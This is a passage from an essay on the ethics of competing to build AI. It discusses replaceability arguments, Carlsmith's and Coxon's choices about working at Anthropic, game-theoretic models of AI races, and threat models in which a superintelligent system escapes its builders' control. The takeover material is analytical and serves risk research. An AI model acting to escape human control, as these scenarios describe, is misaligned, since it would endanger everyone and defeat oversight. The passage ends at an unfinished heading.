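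The period considered also matters. A company that loses 10 per cent of its remaining customers every year will have fewer than half of its original customers after seven years. It may be on its way out of business even if no single year looks like defeat.

The rule lets people support an AI company in the dispute he started with, because many such companies already exist with enormous investment behind them, and nobody is holding back whom a supporter would be exploiting. He is uncomfortable that the same reasoning would excuse a concentration camp guard who was slightly less brutal than the others. The rule also permits mass politics, since the norm against it is among the least effective there are. But he doesn't think a movement may sink to the level of the worst one, and he wonders whether the standard should be the average movement or one's actual opponents. He tentatively concludes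 that neither side is currently violating such a standard.

### Bluffing, copying and skipping tests

Suppose a laboratory's competitors all announce release dates they know they will miss, train their models on copyrighted books without permission, and release those models without safety tests. The laboratory is deciding whether to do the same. To keep the moral question separate from disputes about fair use, assume the books' authors have a right to refuse. This table shows how each writer's test seems to apply.

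| | Announcing a false release date | Copying protected books | Skipping safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carr** | Permitted if legal | Forbidden if illegal | Permitted if no law requires tests |
| **Applbaum** | Forbidden towards customers, perhaps permitted towards rivals | Forbidden unless the authors could reasonably accept it | Forbidden unless the public could reasonably accept it |
| **Heath** | Forbidden | Forbidden if it pushes costs onto authors | Forbidden |
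| **Green** | Forbidden if the laboratory can simply give no date | Permitted if refusing would ruin the laboratory and the harm to authors is small | Forbidden if the tests prevent serious harm |
| **Scott Alexander** | Forbidden unless honesty means defeat | Forbidden unless refusing means defeat | Forbidden unless testing means defeat |

The false release date would be the easiest case for the poker comparison if only rivals heard it, but customers hear it too. Some will turn down a product they could have today to wait for one that isn't coming. Heath would say the laboratory is winning sales by exploiting customers' ignorance. It also has the honest alternative of keeping its schedule secret.

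Carr, the most permissive of these writers about bluffing, would forbid copying authors' work if it is illegal, however many competitors do it. Green might permit it if every competitor already copies, because one more would hardly encourage the practice and one refusal would hardly discourage it. Green's answer would then depend on how badly refusing would hurt the laboratory, how much the authors would lose, and whether the laboratory could afford to pay them.

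Scott Alexander's exception does not distinguish between acts against a rival who broke a norm and acts that harm third parties. Ukraine's army is directed at countries that might attack it. A laboratory that copies books because its rivals do takes something from authors, who have broken no norm. Similarly, a blogger who exaggerates a charity's benefits because other bloggers do deceives his readers. One could narrow the exception to acts against the opponent who broke the norm. Ukraine could then keep its army, and the blogger would have to be honest whether he was losing 10 per cent of his readers or 90. Some people will find this too strict on a laboratory that faces ruin, but it avoids having to decide how large a loss would justify breaking the norm.

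The exception doesn't require weighing harm to the public, and this gap matters most for safety tests. As written, the exception lets a laboratory stop testing its models if testing means it is sure to lose to competitors that don't test. Green's second condition does require weighing that harm, and Heath lists threats to safety among the costs that firms must not push onto others.

The comparison with disarmament also fails. Releasing an untested model protects the laboratory's market position, but it does not protect anyone from another untested model in the way that an army helps to protect a country from other armies. The laboratory may answer that its position matters because it is more careful than its rivals, but that is hard to believe if it has stopped testing.

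Another of Heath's rules is that firms should not oppose new regulations that would correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they lobbied against mandatory seat belts. If a laboratory skips tests only because its competitors do, a law requiring all of them to test would solve its problem. It might still oppose a particular bill in good faith, because the bill was badly written or did not bind foreign rivals. But if it opposes every version, its competitors' conduct is probably not why it skips tests.

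## Whether it matters that someone else would do it

A laboratory that stops testing its models because its competitors have stopped is reacting to what they already do. People who join a harmful project more often defend themselves by saying that if they refused, somebody else would do the work, perhaps with fewer scruples, so refusing would protect nobody. The company that built Emma used this defence, as do many people who work on AI while believing that it is dangerous.

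Replaceability raises a factual question about how much difference one person's refusal makes. It also raises a moral one, because an act might be wrong even if refusing would change nothing.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them all. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to decline. The older chemist replies that the research will go on regardless, and if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would do the work much faster.

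A utilitarian, a consequentialist who measures outcomes by people's welfare, will tell George to accept because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, but he was more interested in how the utilitarian reaches it. The utilitarian holds George just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. George's opposition to the weapons then becomes one consideration among others, and his rival's enthusiasm for them can outweigh it, since a keener rival gives George a stronger duty to help make them. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and the commitments their life is built on.

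Williams accepted that what happens to other people may sometimes matter more than keeping one's principles. In his companion case, a murderer will spare the other captives if you kill one of them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that you should, but he objected to the idea that this was obvious. He gave no rule for how much harm a person should tolerate before setting a commitment aside.

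Integrity can't be George's whole reason for refusing the job, because his keen rival would also be acting with integrity by taking it if he is sincerely committed to chemical weapons. So something must be wrong with the research apart from George's feelings about it, just as Nagel thought murder must already be wrong for committing it to compromise the murderer's moral purity.

### How likely the replacement is

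George's colleague also makes a prediction, and George should check it. Suppose the laboratory will leave the job empty if it can't hire George or the rival. Judging only by outcomes, and leaving aside his salary, George should accept only if

a < q × b

where a is the harm George would do in the job, b is the harm the rival would do, and q is the chance that the rival takes the job if George refuses. If George would bring the weapons forward by six months and the rival by ten, George should accept only if q is above 60 per cent. If George would be just 10 per cent slower than the rival, q has to be above 90 per cent. Someone who offers a small improvement must be almost certain that a replacement exists.

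The defence also depends on what the rival does instead. If George takes the job and the rival finds one at a second weapons laboratory, George hasn't slowed the work down, and two chemists are now making weapons. This is a serious problem for the defence in any field where employers compete for the same few experts. When an AI company hires a cautious researcher, for example, the less cautious candidate can still work elsewhere in the industry.

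George may not be able to keep working slowly for long. The laboratory may dismiss him if he gets little done, and if he works well enough to be promoted, he is no longer slowing the programme.

Finally, several people can use the same excuse at once. If ten qualified chemists want the job, each can truthfully say that if they alone refused, another would take it. But if all ten refused, the laboratory would have nobody to do the work.

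### Causing harm, adding to it and taking part in it

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do the act from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter.

His best-known example concerns the second claim. A hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred armed bandits arrive. If each bandit steals one whole bowl, each has clearly harmed one villager. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, he can say that he made no perceptible difference to anyone, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. But the villagers end up as hungry as they would if the bandits had stolen whole bowls. Glover answered that when it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of that harm.

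This doesn't answer the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. If another bandit is waiting to take my place, the villagers will lose the same number of beans whether or not I join in. Glover thought the excuse had more force in such cases, but that refusing can still make a difference because other people may follow the example. He also discussed the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's idea that lies may come into the world, but not through me. Glover was unwilling to treat that as an absolute rule.

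A person can be involved in a wrong by causing it, contributing to it, or helping others commit it. An engineer who copies all ten million medical records has caused the breach of confidentiality, even if a colleague would otherwise have copied them. Similarly, a hired killer is still a murderer when the client has a second killer waiting. If fifty engineers copy 200,000 records each, each adds to the harm. An engineer who never touches the records but keeps the servers running, knowing what they are for, is complicit in the others' wrong.

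Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be complicit in a harm without making any difference to it. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. Kutz holds each of them accountable anyway, because each intentionally joined in what the group did.

If Kutz is right, people who take part in a wrong are complicit even if someone else would have taken their place. But their complicity doesn't settle what they should do. A clerk who stays in a murderous government's passport office to forge exit papers is complicit in some of what the office does, yet most people would want the clerk to stay.

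### The camp guard

To argue by moral analogy is to start from a case where the right answer is clear and claim that a disputed case is like it in the ways that matter. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argues that you ought to give money to save children starving far away, just as you ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. A critic can reply that the cases differ in some important way, perhaps because many other people could save the distant child. Singer answers that you would still have to go in if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing.

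To test an analogy, we should therefore find out which features explain our verdict on the clear case, then check whether the disputed case has them. It doesn't matter if the cases look very different or if one side finds the comparison insulting.

In his essay on deontological bars, Scott Alexander compared supporting the more careful AI companies to an extreme version of George's choice from an online poll. Respondents had to say whether they would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard.

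The table compares the guard with George and with a safety researcher at an AI company.

| | Camp guard | George | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certainty of harm** | Certain and already happening | Uncertain, as nobody may ever use the weapons | Uncertain and disputed |
| **Intention** | The camp exists to harm its prisoners | The laboratory wants weapons that kill, perhaps only to deter | The company wants a useful product, and the researcher wants it to be safe |
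| **Consent of those at risk** | None | None from the likely victims | None from most people |
| **Power to change the outcome** | Slightly less cruelty to a few prisoners | Somewhat slower research | Possibly large, for better or worse |
| **Freedom to leave** | Free to refuse the job, perhaps not to quit | Limited by money and health | Usually good, though pay and shares are a reason to stay |

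We condemn the guard mainly because the harm is intentional and certain. A guard who is 90 per cent as brutal as the others still beats prisoners. Each beating deliberately wrongs a particular person, who can't be expected to accept as a justification that another guard would have hit harder.

If the guard instead planned to beat nobody and to smuggle food to the prisoners, many people would admire someone who took the job, even though the camp would be just as evil and the guard just as replaceable. So in the original case they must object mostly to what the guard does there, and not simply to the guard's working for the camp.

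Real infiltrators are harder to judge. Kurt Gerstein, a German engineer, joined the SS in 1941 and later said he had done so to find out about its crimes. In 1942 he witnessed the gassing of Jews at Belzec and described it to a Swedish diplomat, hoping the Allies would act. They did not, and Gerstein went on arranging deliveries of poison gas. A German tribunal decided in 1950 that his resistance did not clear him. An insider may have to keep doing harm to stay in a position to prevent it, and the harm is usually more certain than the prevention.

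Anyone who thinks the original camp guard should refuse must reject the general principle that you may take any job that someone worse would otherwise take. A safety researcher then needs a further defence, such as having no intention to harm or having a realistic chance of making the technology much safer.

The comparison does not show that the researcher should refuse, because most of what makes the guard's conduct wrong is absent from the researcher's case. Nobody at the company is trying to hurt anyone, and the harm may never happen. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. The typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly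 severe at 5 per cent. These numbers are frightening, but they describe a harm that might not happen, whereas a camp is certain to harm its prisoners.

However, consent justifies the researcher's job no better than the guard's, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have never agreed to the risk. The researcher's greater power over the outcome can also be a reason not to do the job, since work that makes a model safer may make it easier to sell and so speed up the race.

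Scott Alexander gives another version, in which one company's product has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world and another's has an 80 per cent chance of taking it over. If only one of them will ever exist, helping the second company reduces the danger by ten percentage points. But if both companies finish and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98

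or 98 per cent. The less dangerous company makes the world safer only if it takes the other's place, which is also what George needs to be true of his rival.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written for years about the danger of AI systems seeking power, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains the decision and gives much of the case against it. He thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause or help to cause extinction or something close to it. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose that risk.

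He also thinks that medical and economic benefits can't justify building superintelligence with what we know now. In his view, the only viable justification is "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He adds that people can misuse this justification, for instance when they really just want to take part in building it.

Carlsmith applies replaceability to the company first, and he feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it. A leading company can study alarming behaviour in the most advanced models, share the evidence and support regulation with unusual credibility. He believes that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He warns that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, since some might be making other companies safer. He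 is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling cost to its business, which is a large concession because a more careful company matters most when care is expensive.

Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to work at Anthropic depends entirely on whether the company does more good than harm. In a footnote, he says that someone who joins an institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. Joining a harmful institution therefore normally does harm, but some jobs are exceptions. An accountant at a tobacco company helps it sell cigarettes, while an employee who persuades it to stop advertising to teenagers may do more good than harm.

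According to the same footnote, a job with good effects might still be forbidden, either by a side constraint or by a more sophisticated decision theory (an account of how to choose rationally). Under some decision theories, people should consider everyone who reasons as they do. If George is one of ten chemists who think alike, his refusal is a sign that the other nine will refuse too. He should then choose as if he were deciding for all of them, so he can't justify taking the job by saying that someone else would.

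This reasoning has different results for different jobs. If everyone who worries about AI refused to build more powerful models, development would probably slow down. If they refused instead to do safety research inside the companies, the companies would be left with people who don't worry. So a rule for the whole group might forbid building more powerful models but allow safety research inside the companies.

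Carlsmith relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to do safety work at AI companies, and he doesn't try to settle the question. The intuition is weak evidence, because it is hard to judge one's friends and future colleagues impartially. He knows that the company may distort his views, and says he will manage his finances so that he can easily leave.

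Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every competitor to follow, and stop on its own. He rejects the argument because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't evidence of what they will choose. Stopping alone therefore wouldn't end the race, but it might slow the others, who would have one fewer company chasing them. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

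One reader commented that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not taking the job, and that he had ignored the option of working for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith supports global limits on AI development but thinks people should also work on making the systems safe. He chose not to explain how the job compares with his other options. This leaves a gap in the public argument, because someone deciding whether to join needs to consider both how they compare with their likely replacement and how the job compares with their own best alternative.

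### Critics who see a side constraint

Some critics think that building a machine that might kill everyone is unjustified even if it would stop someone else from building a more dangerous one. Similarly, if several people are plotting to murder Bob, you may not join in with a method that is slightly less likely to work, even if your attempt would keep a more competent murderer away.

Defenders prefer to compare the company to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient if it improves the patient's chances overall. They argue that if humanity faces a 20 per cent risk from other companies, a careful company that lowers the total to 18 per cent has helped, even though it now causes some of the remaining risk itself.

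Neither analogy fits well. Murderers want Bob dead, while AI companies do not want to kill anyone. Surgeons ask for consent unless the patient is unconscious and there is no time to wait, but the public can be asked, and it has governments that can answer for it. If the surgeon is the right model, a company that believes the danger is real ought to tell people plainly how large it thinks the risk is and support laws that would let them refuse it.

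According to one reply to Scott Alexander's essay, whether a job is forbidden depends on what the person taking it believes. This view would narrow the dispute. Nobody objects to working for a company that uses AI to sort recycling. People object to working for the leading companies because of the catastrophe they might cause, so an employee who sincerely sees no such danger lacks the belief that would make the job forbidden. The employee may be badly wrong, but then critics should argue with them about the facts, not accuse them of breaking a moral rule.

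This is a fair account of blame, but it has the awkward result that people who take the danger seriously, like Carlsmith and Hubinger, are blameworthy, while colleagues who never thought about it are blameless. A company could then keep its staff blameless by hiring only people who don't believe in the danger. Anscombe's remark about unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities suggests that we should instead hold people responsible for what they would have believed had they looked into the question honestly. Even then, believing in the danger doesn't by itself make a job wrong, because the belief is also a good reason to do safety work.

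### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon believed the danger was real and left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to a report in To Vima, he had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

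He resigned on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (Paddo, 2026) quotes his account of Anthropic's reasoning: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan reported. Hubinger, who like Marks stayed at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that the company was not clearly on track to have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

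All three could be right. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so by leaving he stopped helping with the part of the project he thought most dangerous. Hubinger and Marks work on controlling and understanding the models. Someone who accepts the same estimate of the risk could think that pretraining researchers should leave and safety researchers should stay, provided the safety work does more than make the race look respectable.

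Anthropic can presumably hire another pretraining researcher to replace Coxon, but his departure also prompted senior colleagues to say publicly that they feared human extinction. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". George's colleague left out this kind of effect when he said that refusing would change nothing.

However, nobody can count on being heard. Paddo reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Even Coxon told a Stanford University audience in November that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).

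At the same event, Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at the leading laboratories before AI took over the work of improving itself. If he meant this as encouragement, he doesn't believe in a side constraint against working there. But he may only have been predicting when human researchers will stop being useful. He mainly proposed that governments coordinate, with an international body verifying that no more than 5 per cent of computing power goes to training new models. Under an agreement like that, if a researcher declined to build a more powerful system, someone else would no longer build it instead.

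Coxon's account of Anthropic is milder than his posts suggest. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He also said that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. In George's case, the equivalent would be the older chemist exaggerating how zealous the rival was.

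## Whether the advantage is real or created by the race

A company that exaggerates how zealous its rivals are may make the exaggeration come true, because rivals who see it rushing have a reason to rush too. Bradley and Saad raise this problem in their story about Emma, an emulated human mind. OpenMind, the company that built her, excuses its mistreatment of her by pointing to less ethical rivals. It deletes versions of her whose values it dislikes, makes her afraid when she has unwelcome thoughts, and tricks her into believing she has escaped so that it can watch what she does. She lives through more than ten million years of subjective time before the first customers use her.

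### An excuse that helps to make itself true

Bradley and Saad reply that OpenMind's excuse has "a perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company acts on it, each becomes the unscrupulous rival that the others fear, whereas no such rival would exist if they all ignored it and treated their emulations decently.

OpenMind could answer their reminder of past atrocities against outsiders by saying that it is protecting other emulations, who are outsiders too. But in the story the company prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes, so a rival would have to be very bad to treat emulations much worse.

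Finally, they argue that the leading company has a special duty not to feed the race. They say little about why, but possible reasons are that the leader sets the pace the others have to match and can usually slow down a little without falling behind. A company in fourth place can more truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing.

These replies work better against the companies as a group than against OpenMind alone. OpenMind can't make every company ignore the excuse. If its rivals have already decided to mistreat their emulations, OpenMind may only lose the market by treating its own decently.

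### Choices that make sense for each and fail for all

Bradley and Saad cite two philosophers who studied this kind of trap. One of them, Donald Regan, imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button (*Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, 1980). If both push, the result is worth 10 to the world. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the most good possible given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. But together they could have produced 10. So everyone can do what consequentialism seems to require of them and still get a worse outcome than they could have had.

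Regan's remedy was for each person to find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. OpenMind would first have to find out whether any rival would agree to treat emulations decently. If none would, then under Regan's rule OpenMind should do the best it can alone, which might still include mistreating Emma.

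Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can fall into the same trap without being selfish. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from a harm or the other's child from a greater harm. If both save their own, both children suffer the greater harm. Two governments that each put their own citizens first can be in this position, so acting on their duty to protect those citizens may leave both populations less safe.

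Parfit discussed political solutions, such as penalties that change people's incentives, and moral ones, such as becoming people who keep their promises. None of these requires one side to hold back while the other continues racing. But a competitor who complains of being trapped in a race has a reason to help end it, and nothing in the story suggests that OpenMind has tried.

### A race in numbers

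A small game with invented numbers illustrates how much the danger of racing matters. Two competitors each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is better whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races.

That is true only if each side considers just its own payoff. If one side races alone, the two sides' payoffs total 5, compared with 6 if both hold back. If the other side joins the race, the total falls to 4. A consequentialist who cared equally about both sides would therefore hold back whatever the rival did, unless the rival's victory would be worse for the world than these payoffs reflect.

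Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe worth −10 to both sides. The expected payoffs become:

- 4 − 14p for racing alone
- 1 − 11p for holding back while the rival races
- 2 − 12p for racing against a rival that races

If the rival holds back, we get 3 by doing the same, so holding back is better once p is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent. But if the rival races, racing is still better for every p below 1, because the catastrophe is then equally likely whatever we do and we may as well compete for the prize. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side does best by matching what the other does.

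Holding back can require a lot of trust in the rival. At a risk of 10 per cent, holding back gains us 0.4 if the rival also holds back and loses us 0.9 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if we are at least 69 per cent sure that the rival will hold back too.

So far, we have assumed that a second racer adds no danger. If the risk stays at 10 per cent with one racer but is higher with two, joining the race becomes less attractive. If the risk with two racers is above 17.5 per cent, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The table shows our expected payoff in each case.

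| | No risk | 10% risk if anyone races | 10% with one racer, 20% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **We race alone** | 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| **We hold back, the rival races** | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Two competitors could easily create a combined risk above 17.5 per cent. If each finishes a system with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the combined risk is 19 per cent. If the race stops as soon as one of them finishes, only one system can cause the catastrophe, and haste alone would have to raise its risk from 10 to 17.5 per cent to reach that level.

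### Models of an AI race

Researchers disagree about which of these games AI resembles, largely because they make different assumptions about the prize and the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from what supporters of racing believe. It assumes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival.

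They argue that, on those assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous. If one state's success would put a rival at its mercy, the rival has a reason to attack that state's data centres before it succeeds. The racing state is safe from attack only if its rival doesn't understand the stakes, can't tell how far the project has got, or expects to win. But a rival that doesn't understand the stakes has no reason to race, and a project this large is hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be so close behind that neither state has time to be careful.

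A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it, if that state failed to control it. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would probably have to arrive in a sudden leap, since gradual progress would let other states catch up or interfere, and that a sudden leap would leave little time to learn how to control it.

This reply works well against people who expect the winner to dominate the world, but less well against those who only want an ordinary military lead. Those people, however, also think that losing would be an ordinary setback, which is a weak justification for a serious wrong.

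Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice, compared with 69 per cent in the game above. Knowing that a race is a trust dilemma is therefore not enough to judge how hard cooperation would be.

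In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) vary the size of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer's victory has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and ask how large C, the loss from a catastrophe, must be for pausing to be the better choice.

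Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The formulas imply that pausing is the best reply to a pause once C is above about 1.6, but that it is the best reply to racing only once C is above about 8.9. Between those values, the states are in a trust dilemma. The second threshold is so high because a state that pauses alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, since its rival will probably win anyway.

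Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves the odds less. A smaller prize also lowers both thresholds.

A clear lead creates a different problem. Suppose the front runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states did the same thing. If the front runner pauses and the other state races, the other state's chance of winning rises from 12 to about 38 per cent. When C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the front runner should pause and the other state should race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", and it is what supporters of racing fear.

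In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence without risk, a very optimistic assumption that favours pausing. The contest ends with the first success, so a second racer adds no further danger, which favours racing. The model's states also agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but real governments may not.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see the danger as large. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the new national safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about C. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and voters who tell pollsters that AI might cause extinction haven't said how much of that risk the government should accept to stay ahead of China.

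Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, without assigning payoffs, that a racing United States could lose to China, start a war or lose control of AI. They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, or if the race made war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

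| | Katzke and Futerman | Roussel and colleagues | Rendall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize for winning** | Decisive military advantage | Varies, up to winner takes all | Possibly decisive |
| **Dangers of racing** | War, loss of control, concentrated power | Loss of control | Defeat, war, loss of control |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | No estimate | 15% if a racer wins | No estimate |
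| **When to hold back** | When the rival can be trusted to | When C is high enough | Now, since China is not clearly racing |

### Whether racing beats mutual restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, and argue that three of its numbers are wrong.

The payoff when both sides race is lowered from 2 to 1, partly because haste weakens safety research. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Racing also removes the option of stopping when a test reveals a danger, which leaves little reason to run the test.

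The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not bring domination. A state might need to be fifteen steps ahead of its rival rather than just one step. Spies could steal the leading model before the gap grew that wide, and a frightened rival could sabotage the data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might widen the gap quickly but would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control.

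Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could bring its own benefits, such as joint work on safety. The result is a trust dilemma.

These numbers were chosen to express the arguments, so they can't confirm them. But the sequence shows which argument matters most. If someone accepts only that a mutual race is worse than people think, racing is still the better choice for each side, whether the other side holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Racing stops being better in both cases once mutual restraint is at least as good as racing alone. Supporters of racing can therefore accept that a race would be dangerous for everyone, but they have to show that winning it alone would be better than not having it.

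Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no real rival is certain to race whatever a state does, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between countries.

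Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about China in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think that American companies and officials did most to spread the idea of a race. Washington has let Nvidia sell fairly advanced chips to China under certain conditions. All of this is public behavior by governments, and a serious military project would presumably try to stay hidden. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a project of this size would show in its energy use, building work and supply chains, the lack of visible signs is some evidence against one.

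Attempts to slow down can also look like racing. Amodei's September call for a slowdown also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). When the leading country plans to be careful while staying ahead, the country behind has no obvious reason to be careful too.

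### People who race without being in a race

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the speed of AI companies doesn't show that going fast is in anyone's interest. This is a reply to the many people who find it absurd to deny that there is an AI race when companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast. By analogy, a hall full of champions might play chess very aggressively when all the prizes are for draughts. They would certainly be playing chess, but they wouldn't be in a chess tournament, and their strategy would be a mistake.

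Her main image is of several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city should not want a bigger horse just because its neighbour is pulling one in.

Grace thinks people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others, and to justify not even trying to coordinate, since they assume rivals are too committed to stop. Both justifications hold only if the incentives favour speed. Evidence that other companies are moving fast doesn't establish that.

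This seems right about a competitor deciding whether to start a race, but it helps less once someone else has started, because the technology a rival builds might endanger you as well. In the game with a 10 per cent risk, racing was the better reply to a racer even though both sides would have preferred no race. A company can therefore be making a sensible choice when it joins a race that should not have started. To show that such a company is mistaken, Grace would have to show that its joining adds enough danger, as in the game where two racers raised the risk above 17.5 per cent.

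### How large the lead is

Bauschard notes that Amodei would let American companies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. How cautious the country can be would then depend on the size of that lead, which people measure in very different ways.

eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese companies were about six months behind. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic thinks the lead in models could grow to 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American systems.

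Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead in AI should be measured in computing power rather than months of research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI systems do more of the work, computing power increasingly replaces staff, because a country with more of it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. On this view, American companies could slow down for a while and lose little. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, including China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, or the controls on chip exports failing.

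Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. No estimate of the lead comes close to that. If he is right, a country that relied on its lead alone would run out of time, although a two-year lead would be much better than a six-month one.

Copying makes a lead less valuable. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which they could use to train their own models. If rivals can do this, a company that advances quickly also helps them advance. Slowing down is then less dangerous than it looks, because they would have less to copy. This effect is limited, since Chinese laboratories also do their own research and would continue it.

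The medical-records case has the same weakness, because the rival could use fake accounts to learn from the laboratory's new model and reopen the six-month gap.

### How bad losing would be

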